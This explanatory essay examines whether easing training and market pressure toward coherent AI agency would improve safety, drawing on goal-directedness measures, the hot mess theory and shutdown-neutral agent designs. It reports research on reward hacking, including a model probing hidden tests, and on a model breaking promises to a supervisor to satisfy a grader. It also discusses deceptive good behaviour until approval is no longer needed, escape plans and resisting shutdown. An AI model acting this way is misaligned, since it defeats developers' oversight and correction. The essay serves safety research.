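# Weakening selection for coherent agency as an AI safety strategy

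## What does it mean to select for coherent agency?

Developers produce AI systems by trying many variants and keeping those that perform well. Training does something similar inside a single model, one small adjustment at a time. Selection pressure is any process in training, design or the market that keeps or strengthens systems with a trait and drops or weakens those without it. Some researchers think such pressure is the main reason AI systems might come to pursue goals consistently. A capable system that consistently pursued a goal its makers did not intend could have reason to gather resources and resist correction. The proposed safety strategy is for developers and regulators to ease this pressure, which may lead to fewer such systems if outside pressure is what creates them.

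### Coherence, goal-directedness and agency

Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they make a favoured outcome more likely, across varied situations. It is not the same as competence, since a weak chess player may try as hard to win as a strong one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its own ability a model puts to use. Their scale runs from 0, the score of a system that acts at random, to 1, the score the model would reach if it fully used the capabilities it had shown on smaller tasks:

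goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-capability score − random score)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choice gives 15 cm on average. A model that measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm, but builds a tower of 17.1 cm, achieves 2.1 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random choice, so it scores 0.7. In the experiment, measurements were noisy and the models could repeat them. Everitt and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between having an ability and using it for a goal still holds.

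Coherence is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals and does not undermine itself. Decision theory has a strict version called expected utility maximization. The agent scores each possible outcome by how good it is, weights each score by the outcome's probability under each available action, and takes the action with the highest total. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent whose preferences do not fit this pattern can lose things it values for no gain.

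Cyclic preferences are the simplest case. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an example with fruit. The agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It starts with an apple and $10, and pays $1 to trade whenever someone offers it a fruit it prefers to the one it holds.

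| Trade | Fruit held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap apple for quince | Quince | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap quince for pear | Pear | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap pear for apple | Apple | $7 |

Every trade was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, yet the agent is back where it began with $3 less. Nothing prevents another round, and after ten trades the money is gone and the agent holds a quince. No assignment of numbers to the fruits fits these choices, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher one than the quince, and the quince a higher one than the apple. The argument assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options, so it may not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no ranking between some of them.

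A system can be coherent or goal-directed without being both. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) discusses a creature that lies twitching on the ground. It counts as perfectly coherent if it assigns a value of 1 to making exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, yet it doesn't steer towards any outcome in the ordinary sense. Grace takes the example from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who argues that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone does not imply goal-directedness. She accepts that such a creature is possible but thinks it is an unlikely result of a system becoming more coherent. A system that starts out caring about money or clicks, and then removes its inconsistencies, will probably pursue money or clicks more shrewdly, and is very unlikely to end up valuing particular twitches.

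A system can also be goal-directed without being very coherent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls such systems pseudo-agents. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, each of the form "in this situation, make this movement". A good designer could choose the responses so that the robot tidies the house, but it would not look for new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent. Grace counts humans as pseudo-agents too, since no physical system can do the full calculation that expected utility maximization requires.

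A milder case comes from an experiment with a real model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a simple grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Its behaviour was clearly directed at the goal but slightly inconsistent. Arghal and colleagues caution against inferring goals from behaviour alone, because a failure may reflect a lack of ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well when good behaviour serves that goal.

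Coherent agency means acting in the world in consistent pursuit of goals over time. These elements can vary separately. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores purpose and coherence on different scales. The purpose scale runs from 0 for a purely reactive system to 4 for one that sustains self-directed agency across contexts. The coherence scale measures whether the system's reasoning is rational and internally consistent.

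The words "over time" also matter, because drastic plans make sense only for an agent that places enough weight on distant outcomes. Grace notes that a person who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the afternoon gathering resources to invest in better chess.

### Three routes to coherence

How could an argument about fruit change a machine? Grace's answer is that it works only through incentives, and she describes three routes.

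An agent may make its own preferences more coherent. Grace imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and cannot attend the morning classes. If the program prefers to save its owner money, it has a reason to revise this policy. According to AI Impacts, such a revision requires that the system can detect the inconsistency, that the likely loss is large enough to matter, that the system treats the loss as a reason to change, and that it can alter its own preferences. A system may fail to meet any of these conditions, and even one that meets them all may create a new inconsistency when it repairs an old one.

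Designers and training may favour coherence. In another of Grace's examples, the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be consistent by its own standards, but together they have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to correct or replace it. Training that rewards success can have the same effect, even if nobody inspects the system's preferences.

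Coherent agents may outcompete less coherent ones. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort reversing earlier decisions. A rival that keeps to one plan gets further with the same resources, so it may gain customers and capital.

Developers control design and training directly, since they decide what to reward and which versions to keep. No single developer controls competition, but regulators can influence it by putting the same limit on every firm. Self-reform is the hardest to influence from outside, though a developer can deny a system the means to rewrite itself or build one with few preferences to reconcile. Grace's tidying robot faces no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its responses leads it to examine itself.

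Nobody knows how strong these forces are. Grace observes that humans still violate the rules of expected utility in well-known puzzles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and AI Impacts says the forces may often be too weak to matter. This uncertainty is a problem for the strategy, because weakening the forces achieves little if they are already weak, and partial measures may not be enough if they are very strong.

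### Training as selection

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to strengthen the tendencies that led to higher rewards. The model need not want the reward. The behavioral selection model uses this fact to predict what motivations training will produce. On this account, a pattern of thought gains influence when it leads to rewarded actions, whatever the pattern is about.

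Very different motivations can therefore survive the same training. A model that learns to write working code may aim at working code, or at a high score from the grader. It may want something else in the future, and write good code now so that its developers don't modify it. Or it may have a set of useful habits with no single aim behind them. All of these can produce the same programs, so the reward strengthens them equally. Only the model that writes good code to avoid modification needs a long-term goal. Selecting for good performance does not necessarily select for coherent agency, then, and whether it does depends largely on which motivations the training method makes easy to learn.

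*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the motivation to satisfy the grader grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each snapshot from the run. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

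This is good evidence that RL can strengthen a motivation that developers did not intend, but weaker evidence about coherent agency. The tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and the method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some further aim. Højmark and colleagues also think reward-seeking may appear in one context and not in another.

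What developers reward matters. Outcome-based training rewards the final result, however the model reached it. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically scores a final answer that a program can check. The RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of model training, describes it as the newest of these stages. Process-based training rewards each step if an overseer judges it sound, regardless of the result it led to. The overseer may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure.

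The difference is clearest in reward hacking, which is earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organization that tests AI systems before release, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. If that trick raises the final score, outcome-based training strengthens it, whereas an overseer who noticed the step could refuse to reward it.

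Training methods also differ in their optimization horizon, which is how many later steps of reward training takes into account when it adjusts an action. In a common formula, the algorithm credits an action with the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and an action earns no credit for setting up a later gain. Training with a very short horizon, usually one step, is called myopic training.

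### The strategy as a chain of claims

The case for weakening selection rests on four claims.

1. Coherence comes mainly from outside pressure, that is, from training, design and markets.
2. Less coherent agency lowers the risk of catastrophe.
3. Developers and regulators can reduce the pressure.
4. The cost is bearable, or firms and governments can share it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If systems become coherent just by becoming more intelligent, weakening selection for coherence will only delay the result. If the hot mess hypothesis is right and more capable systems tend to be less coherent, the selection pressure toward coherence may be weaker than proponents of the strategy assume. Reducing coherence also doesn't establish safety, because a system that pursues a bad goal inconsistently may follow instructions just as inconsistently.

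The fourth claim is about how much capability, speed or revenue a developer loses, relative to rivals, by adopting a restriction. Grace explains why there could be such a loss. A goal-directed system works out how to pursue an objective, while a less agentic one may do almost the same mental labour but needs a person to decide on each task. Buyers will pay to have those decisions automated. They will pay less for systems close to pure maximizers if those systems tend to cause harmful side effects, so Grace doubts that the market favours as much agency as possible. She still expects it to favour more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Such harm is a familiar reason for regulation, and it suggests that voluntary restraint by individual firms will not be enough.

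There are three ways to implement the strategy. Developers can change the training method by rewarding approved steps or shortening the optimization horizon. Developers or regulators can limit long-horizon autonomy, the ability to carry out many linked actions towards a goal without human approval in between. Such limits often apply to the scaffold, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated calls so that it can act over many steps. Finally, a company can deploy AI as a tool-like system, which answers or performs a bounded task on request and leaves people to choose any further action. Changing the training method affects which motivations form, while the other two measures restrict what a finished system can do with the motivations it has. If those two apply to a whole market, they also reduce the incentive to build more agentic systems.

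## Does coherence come mainly from outside pressure?

The claim that coherence comes mainly from outside pressure has two alternatives. Coherence might come with intelligence, regardless of what developers reward. Or intelligence might work against coherence, which would make an AI that pursues goals consistently hard to build even on purpose. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed the second idea in 2023 as the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they hold conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves.

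### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory by surveying people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to guard against bias, nobody told the raters the hypothesis and no rater judged both qualities. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

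The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, possibly because the question combined several ideas. It asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how well the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thinks the first two phrasings make people think of something with one specific aim, which is why a thermostat can outrank Google. But a company with many aims may pursue all of them skilfully. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that people see less purpose in behaviour they find hard to follow.

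In the survey, raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures they considered equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein guessed that evolution explains the gap, because extra intelligence persists only in creatures that use it to survive and reproduce. If he is right, coherence depends on something selecting for it, as the safety strategy assumes. But he also warned that evolution does not always favour coherence. For example, a peacock's tail helps one male outcompete another while making the species as a whole less fit.

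### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, used a measurement instead of opinions. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the spread of individual answers around that average.

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair 30 times, and its code passes a certain check in 18 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the agent averages 0.6, which is 0.4 below a perfect score. Squared bias is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and variance is 0.24. Together they give a total error of 0.4, so error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers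 used a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. A benchmark's score is the total variance across its questions divided by the total error.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about topics such as self-preservation, and they repaired real software (SWE-bench). They usually attempted each question at least 30 times. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

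The most robust finding is that variance accounted for a larger share of models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both.

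Model size had a less consistent effect on error-incoherence and predicted it less well than reasoning length did. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

Two interventions made errors more consistent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to find and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers helped much more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

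### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test which a model learns faster, the right goal or the ability to pursue it reliably. They wrote a program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps on a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, which curves 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained small language-model-style networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then generated its own 2,048-step paths from new starting points.

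Larger networks ended up nearer the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns what to aim at sooner than it learns to stay on course over a long series of steps.

Hägele and colleagues offer a general reason why this might be so. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, each depending on what came before. This makes it a dynamical system, meaning that its present state governs where it goes next. An optimizer is a dynamical system that always moves towards a lower value of some fixed function. Optimizers have measure zero among dynamical systems, so a random draw would practically never produce one. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a language model does not act as an optimizer until somebody trains it to, which takes considerable effort. They add that variance builds up over a series of actions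 unless something corrects it. They did not test either explanation.

If the argument is sound, it supports the safety strategy's premise, because developers would have to work for coherence. But *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives a reply to the appeal to rarity that seems decisive. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero among dynamical systems, yet language models produce it all the time. Training is a directed search, so a property's rarity is little evidence of how easily training will find it. The weaker claim, that optimizers take effort to build, may be true, but developers are already making that effort to sell systems that can handle long tasks.

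### Problems with the measure

Developers have since replaced all the frontier models that Hägele and colleagues studied in summer 2025. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, provides some later evidence. In an expense reimbursement task, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model did not do so reliably. A Doubao model failed consistently, scoring 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* attributes these differences to the way an early step in a long workflow changes what the agent faces later. Three runs are too few to estimate variance well, but the results suggest that newer models can still be inconsistent on long tasks.

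A more serious doubt concerns the measure itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-examined it for the case where a model names a single answer on each attempt. Let r be the share of attempts that give the right answer, m the share that give the model's most common answer, and L a constant. Then approximately:

error = (1 − r) × L

variance = (1 − m) × L

When the most common answer is correct, r equals m. All of the error is then variance, so error-incoherence is 1 no matter how rarely the model answers incorrectly. The table applies these formulas to 100 attempts at one question, with error and variance in units of L.

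| Right answers | Most common answer | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong, 90 times | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40 | Wrong, 60 times | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 90 | Right, 90 times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 99 | Right, 99 times | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A model that gets 10 of 100 answers right and one that gets 90 right are equally consistent, since each departs from its usual answer 10 times. Yet the first has an incoherence score of 0.11 and the second a score of 1. The coding example has a similar problem. For a single check, the score always equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% looks four times as incoherent.

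This casts doubt on the finding about size. As Qwen3 models got larger, their performance improved fastest on the hardest questions, which are also where error-incoherence stayed level or rose. Larger models may simply have moved from usually wrong to usually right on some of those questions. The finding about length is safer, at least when comparing attempts at the same question, because longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

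*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that even a correct measure of this kind would be a poor guide to danger. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost maximal error-incoherence, but it hardly ever fails, so it could still pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same output, meanwhile, counts as perfectly coherent. The essay also distinguishes a lack of ability from a bad aim. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment consistently missed the bottom because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal.

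The method also needs a known right answer, because it measures bias as distance from that answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A system that concealed a goal and answered test questions correctly would show little bias or variance. If the goal occasionally affected its answers, it would look like a friendly system with some noise. The method also counts deliberate randomness as variance, so an expert rock-paper-scissors player, who chooses unpredictably, would seem incoherent.

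One commenter on the essay defends the research by arguing that a highly competent system with the wrong objective should usually fail in the same way, because it is able to pursue that objective consistently. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin instead learned to travel to the right, and did so reliably. Inconsistent failures would then count against the theory that AI systems become competent at pursuing goals before training fixes the goals. The commenter considers this extremely weak evidence about far more capable systems, which seems fair.

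A member of the research team replied to the essay, agreed that some of the writing overstated its implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The measurement covers how inconsistent a finished model is, which doesn't show whether the consistent part came from rewards, training data or the model's own reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues do point to one source of consistent failure. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developer intended. As models become more capable, the first should shrink, along with variance. The second would remain, because a more capable model pursues a badly chosen objective more accurately. What developers reward matters a great deal for this kind of failure. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect poorly specified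 rewards to account for a growing share of errors, and they recommend more research on reward hacking.

### Preferences that nobody trained for

There is also evidence that some coherence appears without anyone trying to produce it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

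They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a distance, in standard deviations, into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and the combined spread is also one unit, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all the choices, the model behaves as though it has a stable ranking.

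The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preference cycles like the one in the fruit example. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

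Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function would make this result trivial if the researchers had been free to invent a function after seeing all the behaviour, as with the creature that values its own twitches. But Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes beforehand and tested their fitted utilities on held-out preference data. A model can fail this test, and the smaller models did much worse on it. Katja Grace replied to Shah that greater consistency will probably sharpen a system's ordinary concerns. Mazeika and colleagues found more consistent rankings over ordinary outcomes, which supports only part of her reply. Whether those rankings drive a model's actions is a separate question.

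Later studies cast doubt on whether a model's stated preferences guide its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured how a model ranked outcomes, then presented outcomes as consequences of the model's work. If the ranking worked like a motive, the model should have done better work for outcomes it ranked highly, but judges who did not know which outcome was at stake found no improvement. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. A model may therefore have preferences that guide its behaviour, but asking it which outcomes it prefers could be a poor way to find them.

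Models' answers also depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, and the results shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. Forced choices between two options were meant to fix this, but they measure a model in one artificial setting. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to a related task, in which a model estimates someone else's preferences. If it estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the cheaper item for the more expensive one. The answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. Those judgments concern other people's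 preferences, so they don't refute Mazeika and colleagues, but they show that a model can make preference judgments without giving consistent numbers.

The larger models ranked 500 unrelated outcomes consistently, though presumably no developer rewarded them for doing so. Some coherence, at least in models' stated preferences, seems to be a by-product of becoming more capable.

### Imitation and self-reform

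Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another, even across model families. They suspect the cause is overlapping data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of largely human text. This explanation is plausible but untested. The models included finished assistants such as GPT-4o, which had gone through further training, so the study can't show which stage produced the consistency.

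Imitation could produce agency because much human writing records people trying to get something done. A model can predict the next line of a negotiation more easily if it can work out what each side wants. It can then behave like someone with a goal, even though nobody has rewarded it for reaching one. The bowl experiment shows this most clearly. Hägele and colleagues trained those networks only to copy the steps of a program that was heading for the bottom, with no reward for reaching it, and the networks headed there too.

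Imitation may also pass on human inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and various sums later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fits its answers closely, as it often does for people. On such a curve, a sum that arrives after t months is worth

value = amount / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. Take k = 1. A payment of $100 today is worth 100 and $150 in a month is worth 75, so the chooser takes the $100. Put both payments off by a year, and they are worth about 7.7 and 10.7, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $150. When the year is up, the preference reverses, even though nothing has changed except the date. Across the models, hyperbolic curves fitted better as scale increased. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this form of discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it is also a standard example of an agent that undoes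 its own plans. Larger models may thus have become more coherent about outcomes and less coherent about time.

Imitation is still outside pressure under the broad definition, because training keeps whatever tendencies help to predict the text. Training favours resemblance to the people who wrote the text, and those people had many conflicting goals. A model trained this way might learn to play many purposeful characters without having any purpose that lasts from one character to the next.

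There is much less evidence for self-reform. None of these experiments showed a system finding and removing a contradiction in its own preferences. The closest evidence is the small gain in consistency from larger reasoning budgets, but that gain concerns corrections to answers rather than goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had reversed. That might lead a system to protect its existing goals, including any contradictions among them, though the researchers say the result does not show that today's models actively resist change.

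A system could also decide that becoming more consistent is not worth the effort. Another commenter on the critical essay argues that this effort would take away from getting what the system wants, and that a very intelligent system may get enough of what it wants despite its inconsistencies. Early repairs would be more worthwhile for a system whose goals have no natural limit, since it would benefit from them for a long time. When Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, he allowed that sufficiently intelligent entities might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He thought researchers should treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

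### Comparing models with and without reinforcement learning

In the most direct test of the premise, researchers would train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one with outcome-based RL and the other on worked examples, without any reward for results. They would then match the copies for ability, since a more capable model can look more purposeful just because it succeeds more often. Finally, they would test whether each copy kept pursuing the same goals as its situation changed. If only the RL-trained copy did, reducing the pressure from rewards would be a promising way to prevent coherent agency. If both did, the cause would be imitation or capability itself.

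The available comparisons fall short of this. Hägele and colleagues plotted the accuracy of Qwen3 models at three stages: after pre-training, after training to follow instructions, and after RL had taught them to reason at length. Accuracy improved noticeably more with size in the reasoning models, which suggests that RL and scale each increase the other's benefit. But the researchers did not compare error-incoherence across the three stages.

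They did measure error-incoherence in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to think step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, it tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, much as it did in Qwen3, but not in Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise in all three families. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on RL for reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the families differ in much more than RL and the measure has the flaw described above. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also reports that in four of the five groups of questions, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the models got larger.

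The strongest evidence that rewards matter still comes from the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, in which the model became far more sensitive to the grader's preferences. They compared snapshots of a single model, so differences between developers or training data cannot explain the change. But the result does not show that a model without RL would have no goals.

The broad premise, that models become coherent agents through training of some kind, therefore holds. Nothing here suggests otherwise, and no experiment has shown a model making itself coherent. The narrower claim, that coherence comes mainly from rewarding results, remains unproven, because imitation can also produce goal-directed behaviour and more capable models seem to have more consistent preferences. This limits what changing the reward can achieve. A developer who stops rewarding outcomes removes one source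 of coherent agency, but the model will already have learned from its training text how people pursue their goals.

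## Would a less coherent system be safer?

An AI system can do harm by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by acting erratically with no steady goal. Sohl-Dickstein compares the harm from erratic systems to industrial accidents. He thinks such harm is more likely than a takeover by a machine with a slightly wrong goal, and easier to foresee.

### Hidden goals and visible accidents

A system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. For example, a purchasing agent might aim to place as many orders as possible, while its owner wants a well-stocked warehouse. When stock is low, the agent places the orders its owner wants. Once the warehouse is full, it keeps ordering, and by then the owner may have trusted it with a larger budget. A system that understood its situation could also behave well deliberately until it no longer needed its developers'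 approval. An erratic system would not time its mistakes, so they should appear in testing about as often as in use.

Rare errors weaken this contrast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent deletes the wrong database once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error. If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, the copies will delete about 100 wrong databases a day. Backups would make this a nuisance, but where nobody can undo the action, the developer may not discover the error until it has caused a disaster.

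Copies of a system that share the same wrong goal may all act on it when the same opportunity arises. Erratic copies make different mistakes, so they are unlikely to work together towards a harmful result, but the harm from those mistakes does not cancel out. If one patient gets too little of a drug and another gets too much, both may be harmed.

Consistent failures can also be easier to find. A developer can reproduce a fault that appears in every run and check whether a repair worked, while an erratic fault may not recur on the next attempt. However, a wrong goal is hardest to detect when it produces good behaviour in every test and bad behaviour elsewhere. Erratic behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee safety either, since a very capable system could fake it.

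### When capability outweighs incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein recognized that a system might become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggested a rough formula:

effective capability = raw capability × coherent fraction

The coherent fraction is the share of a system's capability that it applies consistently to its objective. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

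| System | Raw capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Newer | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 |

The newer system is a third as coherent but more than three times as effective. It would become less effective than the older one only if its coherent fraction fell below 0.09. The same pattern can occur gradually. If raw capability doubled and the coherent fraction fell by a fifth each year, effective capability would still grow by 60% a year.

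Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could and should measure effective capability by experiment. The formula may be too simple, because it treats the rest of the system's capability as wasted. The newer system has 700 units of capability that do not serve its main objective, and some of these may cause harm of their own.

Critics of the hot mess theory reply that the danger comes from a system's influence on the world, which could be disastrous if it is large enough and people cannot direct it, however inconsistent the system is. One critic cites the US Congress, which raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey placed among the least coherent organizations. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would probably still pursue useful intermediate aims, such as gathering resources. The reply is persuasive because seeking power requires some coherence, but not near-perfect coherence. Lower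 coherence makes a system safer only if it reduces the system's harmful influence.

General unreliability might make a system safer by causing long plans to fail. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step, it completes a 5-step task about 95% of the time and a 100-step plan about 37% of the time. A secret plan to escape human control would probably need many steps. But so do many of the jobs that customers pay for, and developers work hard to make agents reliable at them, partly through scaffolds that check and retry each step. Unreliability also affects safety behaviour, such as asking permission before a risky action. A more promising approach is to remove one dangerous part of coherence and keep the rest.

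### Preferences about shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes removing an agent's preferences about how long it runs. He intends this as a safeguard in case developers fail to give the agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, consisting of the situations it meets and the actions it takes before shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent that satisfies POST may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

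POST requires the agent to have a preferential gap between short and long trajectories, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. Indifference would not be enough, because a slight improvement to the long trajectory would make an indifferent agent prefer to keep running. Thornley's example of a preferential gap is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because mint with and without chips would both have to equal pistachio, so the preferences are incomplete. A POST agent's gaps are more extreme than a person's, since no improvement, however large, would make it prefer one length of trajectory to another.

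Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between running for different lengths of time need not resist shutdown at random. He says that an agent in the real world can never be certain how long it will run, so resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities of different lengths. He argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally would not bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin. He calls this behaviour neutrality.

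His main example is an agent that has learned to care only about making paperclips. It can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

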